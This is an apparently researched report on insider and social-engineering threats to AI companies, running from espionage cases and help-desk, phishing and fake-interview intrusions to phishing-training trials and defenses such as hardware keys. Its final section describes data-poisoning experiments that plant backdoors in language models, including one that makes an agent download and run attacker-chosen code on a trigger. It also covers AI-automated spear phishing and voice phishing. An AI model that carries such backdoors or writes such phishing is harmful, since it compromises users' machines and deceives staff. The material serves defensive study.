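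A recent British case shows that someone in a low-ranking job can interest a foreign state. David Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin, passed information to Russia, including colleagues' names and home addresses. According to NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, few staff were in the building during the pandemic, so he could reach sensitive material he had no reason to see. He is serving 13 years and two months, and the embassy spent more than £800,000 on new security measures.

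Smith was hostile to Britain, lonely and drinking heavily, and money seems to have mattered only later. NPSA points out that spies can get used to the extra income and carry on after the original grievance has faded. The motives recorded at arrest may therefore differ from those that made the person start spying.

### Recruitment by invitation

Intelligence services often begin with a request that an honest professional would accept. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, wanted to know how GE Aviation made the fan blades and casings of its jet engines from light composite materials. In March 2017 an official at a university in Nanjing contacted one of the company's engineers through LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk there. The engineer went that June and met Xu, who used a false name and said he belonged to a local science association. The hosts paid the engineer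 $3,500 and covered his travel.

So far he had given a lecture, as engineers often do, but he had also taken money from people he barely knew and had not told his employer about the trip. The FBI found out and interviewed him at work in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate.

GE and the FBI let the engineer's contact with Xu continue under their control, although GE could have ended it by dismissing him. The engineer sent Xu a short document that GE had approved, with a confidentiality warning on it. Xu followed up with technical questions, then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. The engineer sent him a list that GE had edited. Finally, Xu proposed a meeting in Europe and wanted the engineer to bring the laptop.

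Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he arrived for the meeting. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage. A judge sentenced him to 20 years, but the United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese contact, used consulting in much the same way. Herbig recounts that Kuo met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at a country club and suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong at $800 to $1,500 each. Fondren returned to government work with a Top Secret clearance and kept writing the papers, now drawing on classified reports. Kuo told another source, a Pentagon weapons analyst, that the information was going to Taiwan. People recruited this way may believe they are helping an ally or a business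 partner.

A recruiter has to choose a target before making an invitation. The Justice Department (2025) charged two Chinese nationals, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, with acting as unregistered agents of China. According to the complaint, Chen visited a Navy recruitment centre and photographed a board that listed new recruits' names and hometowns, most of them in China. The alleged conduct was more about scouting for recruits than obtaining secrets from them. A recruiter can compile a similar list for an AI company from its public staff pages and its researchers' own profiles, without a visit.

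The US research organisation MITRE tested whether employees report such approaches. It used real messages from foreign adversaries to prepare three approaches, each more explicit than the last, and sent them to employees. No more than 39% reported them (MITRE's *Economic Espionage*).

A 39% reporting rate protects a company better against a broad campaign than against a careful recruiter. If ten engineers get the same approach and each decides independently whether to report it, the chance that the company hears about it is above 99%. If the recruiter writes to only one engineer, the company will usually hear nothing. Letting staff report a first mistake without fear for their jobs matters most in the second case, because the engineer may already have accepted a fee or a free trip.

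### Bought access at Twitter

In 2014 and 2015, Saudi officials obtained information about government critics through two employees of Twitter (now X). Ahmad Abouammo managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah helped keep the site running. Neither was a senior engineer, but both could look up the email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts, although their jobs gave them little or no reason to do so.

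Abouammo met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, later Saudi Arabia's crown prince, in London in December 2014 and received a luxury watch. He then looked up details of an anonymous critic's account. The aide sent him at least $300,000 through a relative's bank account in Lebanon, some of it after Abouammo had left Twitter. His lawyers argued that he had only been doing his job and that the payments were for legitimate consulting. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and other charges, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

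Prosecutors allege that Alzabarah accessed data on more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, after meeting the same aide. Twitter confronted him in December, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has not stood trial.

He allegedly made thousands of lookups over six months with an ordinary employee's login. Allowing lookups only for an open request would have blocked most of them without anyone having to judge his loyalty. The same limit would have helped Coinbase.

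### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

AI researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and answer strangers' questions about their work. Los Alamos could forbid all of this, but an AI company that tried would struggle to hire. The GE engineer is a closer parallel, because he too worked in a field where an invitation to lecture is a compliment. A company can let staff accept such invitations if they disclose who is paying and have someone check their slides. Halting publication can also reveal that work is secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that it had become secret.

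The leading AI companies also hire from all over the world, but Herbig counted only American citizens, so her figures cannot show whether foreign employees are more or less likely to spy. Of the spies she counted, 65% were born in the United States, according to a summary of her 2008 study by Secrecy News, a bulletin on government secrecy. Hall and Greenglass were both born in New York. Recruiters look for people with ties to the recruiters' own country, as Xu did, and a government can put pressure on relatives who still live there. Employees with such ties may need more help from the company's security staff. Treating them as suspects would discourage the reports that a company most needs. At GE, the man Xu approached became the main witness against him.

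High pay raises the bribe a spy must offer, but it doesn't remove the risk. An engineer with several million dollars in shares has much to lose and would probably refuse $1,500 for an opinion paper, but a help-desk worker or an annotator might accept it. Money was also irrelevant to Hall, who thought that a dangerous technology should not belong to one country. Some AI researchers hold similar views about their own work, usually with no thought of stealing anything, and a company is more likely to learn of their objections if it gives them a way to raise them openly. Other insiders may help a spy because they want recognition or as a favour to a friend.

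The largest difference from the historical cases is that a spy at an AI company can steal model weights, which are closer to a finished product than a design is. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and train thousands of workers before it tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Someone who steals an algorithmic insight has similar work left to do.

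A company has to prevent weights from being copied, because catching the culprit six months later, as Twitter did, or five years later, as with Fuchs, would be too late. But strict technical limits on access to the weights may push attackers towards the few people who can still read them. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* mentions cases in several infrastructure sectors in which outsiders cultivated an employee because spear phishing had proved too difficult. According to American prosecutors, Xu's bureau ran a similar operation in 2014, in which an employee at a French engine maker's plant in China used a USB stick to put malware on a visiting colleague's laptop.

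## Intrusions that began with a deceived employee or a false applicant

Companies, regulators and investigators have published reports on many intrusions that began with a deception. In most of them, the attacker contacts someone, gets a first login or infects a first computer, uses it to reach people or systems with more access, and then steals or breaks something. Gaining that further access can take from a day to several months, so a company that misses the first deception may still have time to find the intruder.

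### Attempts on OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2024 an outside security team told OpenAI that a hacking group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) attributes the emails to a suspected China-based group whose known targets had previously been political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of error messages while a hidden program let the group control the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

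OpenAI found that its filters had stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. The group had also written to some employees' personal accounts, which company filters do not cover, and OpenAI did not say separately what happened to those messages. That month, the security company Proofpoint reported that a campaign using the same malware had targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation.

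The tip also led OpenAI to several ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the emails. Their users had asked for variations on a job-recruitment message and for attachment names that would not be blocked. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that its models had given the group nothing it could not have found elsewhere.

Anthropic described a different kind of attempt in its 2026 stock-market filing, in which people applied for jobs under false identities. The company expects more of these attempts, Constantin reports, but it did not say in the filing how many there had been or whether any of the applicants were hired. Anthropic wrote that the attempts had already happened, and it would gain little by inventing them, although companies tend to list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits. Some of the applicants may have belonged to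 the North Korean scheme described below, which has reached hundreds of American employers, but that is only an inference.

### Help-desk deception at Twitter and Marks and Spencer

In July 2020 hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others, and promised to double any bitcoin that readers sent them. They had phoned Twitter employees, pretending to be from the company's IT department, and four employees gave them their login details, according to Orrick's *NYDFS urges regulating social media companies following hacks* (2020), a summary of an investigation by New York's financial regulator. Staff were working from home because of the pandemic and often had trouble with the remote-access system, so a call about it was believable.

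The first Twitter employees the hackers deceived could not change users' accounts. The hackers used these employees' logins to read internal pages about the tools for changing accounts, then targeted people who had access to those tools. Reuters reported at the time that more than 1,000 people had access. Twitter required a second login step, but the hackers got past that too. Phishing-resistant sign-in is designed to prevent this.

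Twitter got its first clue on 15 July, when some of the people the hackers had phoned reported the calls, according to CPO Magazine. By 8:41 that evening the company had shut the hackers out of the remote-access system. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that they had compromised 130 accounts and stolen more than $118,000 in bitcoin. They could have done far more harm with that access, for example by posting a false statement from a presidential candidate's account.

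The regulator blamed Twitter's management as well as the four employees. Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019, and CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures* notes that the company had not strengthened its security for remote work. If staff had known to hang up and call the IT department back on a published number, the deception would probably have failed.

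The attackers who targeted the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) in April 2025 apparently got a contractor's support desk to reset the password of an account with administrator rights, according to an analysis from King's College London. M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had convincingly impersonated someone whose details they had.

M&S has not published the steps of the reset, so it is unclear whether the desk skipped a check or followed one that was too weak. Training and supervision might help if the agent skipped a check. But if the desk accepted personal details as proof of identity, a caller who had obtained those details, for example from a breach like the one at Mercor, would get past even a careful agent.

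In a 2025 lawsuit, the cleaning-products company Clorox alleged that agents at its IT contractor, Cognizant, had given a caller new passwords in 2023 without checking who he was. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk work and that Clorox was responsible for its own security.

A help desk can verify a reset request by phoning the employee on the number in the staff directory or by asking the employee's manager to confirm it. For an administrator's account, it can also require a second agent's approval. These checks add a few minutes to each reset and annoy people who are locked out, so a help desk that is judged on speed may resist them.

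M&S could not take online clothing orders for seven weeks, according to Sharecast News. Logistics Matters' *M&S tallies cost of cyber attack at £131 million* (2026) gives the figure as six weeks and reports that the National Crime Agency has made several arrests. The hackers took customers' names, addresses and order histories, but no financial details.

Marks and Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) record £131.3 million of costs related to the incident and £100 million of insurance payments. Sharecast News gives an estimate of £300 million in lost operating profit. If the three figures do not overlap, the attack cost about £331 million after insurance. The profit estimate is plausible because the accounts show that operating profit fell by £264.6 million in fashion, home and beauty and by £47.3 million in food, although the attack did not cause all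 of that fall.

### North Korean remote workers

For years, North Korea has sent IT workers to apply for remote jobs abroad under false or stolen identities. Most seem to want the wages, which go largely to the government. They still count as placed insiders because they lie about who they are and work for a sanctioned state.

The workers need help inside the United States. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept employers' laptops running in her home so that people working abroad appeared to be in the country. Prosecutors said she helped them get jobs at 309 US companies, and that the scheme brought in more than $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, less than many American software engineers earn in a year, which suggests that many of the jobs did not last long. Chapman pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

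An indictment announced in St Louis in December 2024 alleges that 14 North Koreans earned at least $88 million over about six years. Prosecutors allege that managers expected each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and that some workers stole source code and threatened to publish it unless their employers paid. The defendants were outside the United States when prosecutors announced the charges, so a trial was unlikely.

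In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a scheme that had allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. According to prosecutors, someone abroad used the scheme to open files, including technical data under US export controls, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Victim companies spent at least $3 million on lawyers and network repairs.

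KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise social engineering, described in unusual detail how it hired a false applicant in 2024 as a software engineer for an internal AI team. He used a real American's stolen identity and an altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. Soon after his work laptop arrived, its security software detected malware being loaded onto it. He gave KnowBe4's security team an excuse and then stopped responding, and the team cut the laptop off within about 25 minutes of the first alert. KnowBe4 said it lost no data, partly because it gives new staff very little access.

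A worker who only does the job and collects the pay will not set off that kind of alarm, but the employer may still notice a late change to the laptop's delivery address or several employees sharing a bank account. If it does, it should cut off access before confronting the worker, because the FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers had held stolen code for ransom after their employers discovered them.

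Poor work used to be another clue. But Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were relying on its Claude model to pass technical interviews and keep jobs at large technology companies, although they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without it. Models have improved a lot since then, so competent work is now weaker evidence that an applicant is honest.

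The scheme shows that false applicants can pass ordinary hiring checks in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that a spy could join the team that trains a leading model, because a job that requires regular office attendance is much harder to do from abroad. Suppliers that hire annotators and programmers remotely are more exposed.

### Sham interviews and the Binance theft

Attackers can also pose as the employer. In 2024 someone posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn sent malicious code, disguised as a coding test, to an employee of Ginco, a Japanese company that made cryptocurrency wallet software. The employee copied the code, which gave the attackers access they later used to steal bitcoin worth $308 million from DMM Bitcoin, an exchange that was a Ginco customer. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation.

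The FBI has blamed the same group for the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. North Korea denies responsibility. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Secret Service supported the FBI's attribution. Binance published a report on the intrusion five days after the theft. The table below follows the accounts of that report in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) and Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), except for the last column, which is inference.

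| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What could have stopped or slowed them |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team through a tampered developer tool, and learned what he and his colleagues did | Letting staff install tools only from a checked internal source |
| September | Posed as a company that was hiring, and gave a second engineer a coding test that contained malware | Running outside code only on a separate, disposable system |
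| 20 October | Used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems | Preventing the AI tool from acting on other employees' machines |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers | Requiring a second person's approval for new scripts and large transfers |
| The next four hours | Kept moving funds after Binance had noticed | A rehearsed way to revoke the attackers' permissions |

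Binance caught the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the wallet team. After a breach like that, a company can warn the people whose roles were exposed and watch their accounts more closely for several months.

The second engineer was looking for a new job when a supposed project director contacted him on a genuine recruitment platform. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, the attackers also showed him a social media account with personal photos and videos, which Binance considered more advanced than earlier deceptions of this kind. Constantin mentions a later video interview with the supposed chief executive, but Landymore writes that the follow-up took place over text.

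On the day of the theft, the attackers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and Binance had to devise new ways to revoke the attackers' authorisations during the theft. By 3 November it had frozen about $2.85 billion, roughly 45% of the total, and it has promised to cover customers' losses. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

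Only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to wallets, a person familiar with the theft told Reuters. An AI company would restrict access to its weights similarly. The Binance attackers identified those engineers and reached them through a colleague's computer, so a company that limits access to a few people also needs to protect them from attacks through other employees' computers.

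Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that everything else was a classic technique that needed no AI model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The Ginco case supports his view of the coding test. Binance's view of the fake social media account conflicts with his, but a more polished lure is a smaller change than an internal tool that helps an intruder get into colleagues' computers. Staff at AI companies use such tools heavily, so their employers have particular reason to limit what the tools can do.

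Segal also doubted that training could teach engineers to recognise a sham interview, because genuine coding tests also involve downloading and running unfamiliar code. He recommended running such code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, but this advice does not promote it.

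An engineer who suspects a trap may keep quiet because reporting it means admitting to a job search. Segal suggested that employers promise not to punish anyone who makes such a report, and said he did not know whether fear of reporting had been a factor at Binance. AI engineers hear from recruiters constantly, so the promise would be a small concession for their employers and might bring a warning weeks earlier.

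### Failed attempts and missing denominators

Companies usually publish a detailed report only after an attack has done damage they cannot hide. An engineer who ignores a false recruiter may not tell anyone, and a help desk that refuses a suspicious caller has no reason to announce it. SweetSpecter is an exception, but OpenAI's filters blocked the work emails, so the case provides little evidence of how many employees would have opened the attachment.

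The figures from the Twitter and Chapman cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because they count only the successful attempts. Four Twitter employees gave up their credentials, which would be half of those called if the hackers called eight people, but only one in 20 if they called 80. The figure of 309 companies in the Chapman case includes only employers that hired a false worker, not those that rejected one.

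Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, a rare public count of failed attempts. The count can't give a reliable success rate, even though treating the theft as the 58th attempt would produce a figure of 1.7%. A "threat" might be one email or a campaign that lasted months, the theft involved at least two separate deceptions, and nobody knows how many attempts Binance missed or how many failed without being stopped.

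Early reports can also be wrong about how an attacker got in. Hours after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* described one compromised engineer's laptop, and four days later it described a five-month operation involving several. Victims write most of these accounts and have some reason to stress the attacker's skill over their own mistakes. A company that wants to know how often its staff would be deceived has to send them test messages and count every response.

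## Field trials of phishing and of training against it

Many large employers already run phishing simulations, in which they send staff a harmless imitation of a scam email with a link that records who clicks. In many companies, anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake. Security firms sell these pages as training, on the theory that people learn best just after an error.

A company cannot tell from its click rate alone whether training works, because some phishing emails are much more tempting than others. Researchers therefore assign employees at random to a trained group or an untrained control group, and send both groups the same emails. With thousands of people in each group, differences in age, job and caution roughly even out, so any remaining difference in clicks probably comes from the training.

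### Training after a click

UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, ran one of the most detailed trials in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight months of test emails, in which 19,789 staff were sent ten different messages. Staff in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, and each format had a general version and a version adapted to the email that had fooled them.

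In an average campaign, about 14% of the control group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. This difference is unlikely to be chance in a trial of this size, but the choice of email mattered far more. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Fewer than 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month. The hospital's compulsory annual course didn't seem to help, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

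*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an even worse result from an earlier trial. A large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half the employees saw a training page if they took the bait, for example by entering a password. That half clicked 3,593 times, while the other half clicked 3,087 times. The page may have given false reassurance. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe, though only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey.

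In the same trial, a warning banner on a suspicious email cut clicks by about two-thirds, and a short banner worked about as well as a detailed one. But the company put these banners only on its test emails, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test.

Training before the test has also done poorly. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training, then sent each person one test email. They found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. But the untrained group had only 462 people. If about 10% of them clicked, the margin of error on their click rate alone would be nearly three percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego.

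None of these trials took place at an AI developer, and Lain and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to companies full of specialised IT workers.

### Completing a course and benefiting from it

Companies often report how many employees have completed their training, but a high completion rate is weak evidence that the training worked. At UC San Diego, more than half of the training sessions shown to staff after they clicked on a phishing email ended within ten seconds, and 24% of sessions were completed. Staff who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who left it unfinished. The exercise may have taught them something, or they may have been more careful to begin with.

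Ho and colleagues think the exercise probably taught something to the people who completed it, because people who completed the static page showed no such improvement. But those who completed the exercise may have been more careful to begin with, since finishing it meant answering every question, while finishing the static page took only a click at the bottom. The 1.7-point difference avoids this problem because it compares everyone assigned to training, including those who closed the page at once, with everyone in the control group.

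Comparing people who clicked with people who didn't can mislead in the other direction, by making the training page shown after a click look more harmful than it is. At a large research university, 20% of staff who clicked on one test email also clicked on the next, against 9% of those who had not clicked. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined records of 19,341 employees over 17 campaigns and attributed most of the gap to lasting differences between people. They estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

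### The case for training

Defenders of training can point out that these trials mostly tested basic, forgettable web pages. Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or gave clear instructions for reporting, but rose slightly after pages that marked up the warning signs in the email. The university had not assigned the page designs at random, so the findings justify testing such pages but don't prove that they work.

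Frequent reminders may matter more than course content. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that simulations helped by reminding people that phishing exists, and that employees rarely read the training material. A company could get the same benefit from a short message.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the most favourable recent result, a 52% fall in susceptibility after six to eight months of continuous simulations with immediate feedback. Its authors concede that their methods did not rule out every other explanation. They also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing, which is a good reason to start training in the first week.

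Training can also encourage people to report suspicious messages, an effect Ho and colleagues did not study. One report can protect everyone who has not yet opened the email. In a test on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 16.8% reported the email and 7.2% clicked, according to Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026). Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, the company would probably get its first report within five minutes. In the last five months of their trial, employees' reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, and security staff had to check only one or two reports a day by hand.

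It is less clear that courses improve reporting. *Does Phishing Training Work* (2025), an early poster from the project at the financial technology firm, stated that interactive training had raised reporting by 37%, but the full trial did not confirm this. Rozema and Davis found that, for 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and staff group, someone reported the email before anyone clicked, but this happened about as often without training. An easy reporting button and a quick reply may achieve as much as a course. In Lain and colleagues' trial, employees who were told that they had correctly spotted a phishing email went on to report more.

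### Emails written by AI

Personalised phishing emails used to take attackers a lot of time because somebody had to research each target. AI has greatly reduced that time. The table shows three experiments, whose click rates are not directly comparable between rows because the researchers recruited people differently.

| Experiment | People | Ordinary phishing email | Email by a human expert | Email by AI | AI with human help |
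|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | About 4% | 24% | 10% | Not tested |

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 did clearly worse than emails people had designed to exploit psychological weaknesses. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested an AI tool that searched the web for information about each volunteer and wrote them a personal email. As many people clicked on these emails as on emails written by experts. The study later appeared in a journal as Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*.

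With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates could be 20 percentage points higher or lower than those measured. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied, and thought they had signed up for marketing emails. The experiment shows that AI could write convincing personal emails in 2024, but it doesn't show that AI matched experts.

A much larger trial at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany gives a more realistic picture. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested software that started with only employees' email addresses. It searched for each address, summarised what it found and wrote an email based on the summary, for about three cents each. Of 3,310 employees sent these emails, 10% clicked. A senior researcher also wrote 100 emails using the same kind of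 public information, spending seven minutes on each, and 24% of recipients clicked.

The university had warned staff a week earlier that tests were coming, which probably lowered the click rates. The attackers' software also used only freely downloadable models that could run on the researchers' own machines. Czybik and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound, and today's leading models would probably do better. But the university let the test emails through its spam filter, which would have caught some real phishing emails.

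Czybik and colleagues say AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. This probably overstates the effect, because most people who got generic emails had no public information online, while everyone who got a personalised one did. Among the 600 people with public information who got generic emails, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and on how much the software had found about them. Personalised emails also worked worst on the people with the longest online profiles. Removing staff biographies from a company website may therefore protect staff less than it seems to.

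AI can help defenders too. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify 381 emails. It was right about 97% of the time and flagged no genuine emails. A company could use such a model to decide which emails get a warning banner.

### Phone calls

Voice phishing, in which attackers phone their targets, overtook email phishing as a way into organisations in 2025, according to a report by the security firm Mandiant that the North Carolina Department of Information Technology summarised in *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026). Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that employees were 40% more likely to fall for a simulated call than for a simulated email, according to *KnowBe4 combats voice-based threats with simulated vishing*, a Technology Decisions article about a company that sells such tests.

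Experiments with AI callers are harder to run ethically. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) had volunteers play company employees with invented secrets, then had an AI system phone them without saying it was AI. A larger study by Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), asked 4,100 American adults how they would respond to scam calls that they heard or read. Of these, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to as many as 36% when the caller posed as a relative in trouble. People may act differently on a real call than they predict in a survey, and neither study measured how an engineer would respond to someone posing as a colleague.

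The caller's script seems to have mattered more than how human the voice sounded, according to SecureLogix's *The Script, Not the Voice, Is What Makes AI Voice Phishing Work* (2026), a summary republished by a phone-security company. If so, teaching staff to listen for an artificial voice is less useful than teaching them to hang up and call back on a known number.

### One mistake among many people

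If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of being fooled, the chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for a campaign against everyone who can access a particular secret.

| People with access | Chance for each person | Chance that at least one is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 300, after training | 1.5% | 98.9% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
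| 20, after training | 1.5% | 26% |

Training in this example prevents a quarter of mistakes, about twice the proportional benefit at UC San Diego. But it makes almost no difference to the attacker's chance of fooling at least one of the 300 people, which is enough to steal a secret they can all read. To lower that chance as much as cutting the group to 20 would, training would have to reduce each person's chance of being fooled from 2% to about 0.13%. Training does reduce the expected number of victims from six to 4.5, which helps when each compromised account adds to the damage.

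At the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the chance that at least one person clicks is 88% even in a group of 20. But a click alone does not usually give the attacker an account. On many fake sites, the victim must also sign in, and a company can choose a sign-in method that fails there.

### Sign-in that fails on a fake site

Many companies ask for a temporary code as well as a password. An attacker can get past this by building a fake login page that collects both, then typing them into the real site before the code expires. Hardware security keys and passkeys prevent this attack. A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, and a passkey does the same job from a phone or laptop.

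When an employee registers a key with a site, the device creates a secret number that it never reveals and links it to the site's web address. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge, the browser checks the page's address, and the device uses the secret number to sign the challenge. On a lookalike site the address does not match, so the device produces no signature the attacker could use, even if the employee is fooled.

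Hardware keys stopped a real attack on the internet company Cloudflare. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 of its employees received text messages within a minute, linking to a copy of the company's login page. Three of them entered their passwords, according to Cloudflare (2022). The attackers tried to use the passwords but could not get past the hardware keys, which every employee had to use for every application. Attackers got into Twilio, a communications company that suffered a very similar attack around the same time.

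Employees began reporting the messages almost at once. The security team confirmed within about three minutes that work devices were blocking the fake site, and it warned the whole company within ten. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees, and it encourages staff to report anything suspicious, even though more than 90% of reports turn out to be harmless. Its experience supports both using the keys and encouraging reports, but only the keys stopped the attackers from using the three passwords.

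This account comes from Cloudflare itself, which sells some of the other products it credits. But Cloudflare buys the keys from outside suppliers, and its explanation of why they worked follows from their design. It reported no successful phishing attack since introducing the keys, though it did not rely on them exclusively until February 2021. Ho and colleagues also suggest that hardware keys, or password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct site, may be a better use of money than more training.

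These keys do nothing about bribery, and they fail if a caller persuades the help desk to remove the key or register a new one. If the company lets people who have lost a key use a texted code instead, attackers will ask for the code.

An attacker can also steal the temporary token that a website gives the browser after an employee signs in, which saves the employee from logging in again on every page. Malware that copies the token can let the attacker into the account without the key, and a sham coding test like the one sent to Ginco's employee can install that malware. Companies can make stolen tokens less useful by letting them expire quickly, accepting them only from the original device and asking for the key again before sensitive actions.

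## Experiments on poisoning: how much harm one data worker could do

A hardware key can keep a thief out of an annotator's account, but it can't stop an annotator who wants to corrupt the model. Researchers have poisoned their own models, mostly small ones, to find out how much bad data such a person would need. The amount depends heavily on the stage of training.

### Documents, demonstrations and ratings

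Someone who adds a document to the pretraining data chooses every word of it, but it is one among millions. Post-training uses far fewer demonstrations, which are example answers written by annotators. The model learns to imitate these answers, so a dishonest annotator can write examples of exactly the behaviour they want.

Ratings give an annotator much less control. The model produces two answers to a request, and the annotator picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to requests. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is an answer's score. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A leads by two points. The main model then writes new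 answers, and the developer's software reinforces the ones that score highly.

A corrupt rating therefore has to change the reward model's scores in one round of training, and those scores have to change the main model's answers in a second. The annotator cannot write those answers, so a high score for harmful behaviour has no effect unless the main model happens to produce some. By contrast, the main model learns directly from a poisoned document or demonstration. Some developers also train the main model directly on ratings, without a reward model, which removes one of the two rounds.

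### Poisoned pretraining documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a simple backdoor, which would make the model write gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

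The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which was 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. Because the number needed is small and fixed, one person could carry out the attack, and a company can't protect itself by training on more data. The attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, while the poison gets harder to find.

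Gibberish is a nuisance that users would soon report. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer, and poisoned only the pretraining data. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when it encountered the trigger.

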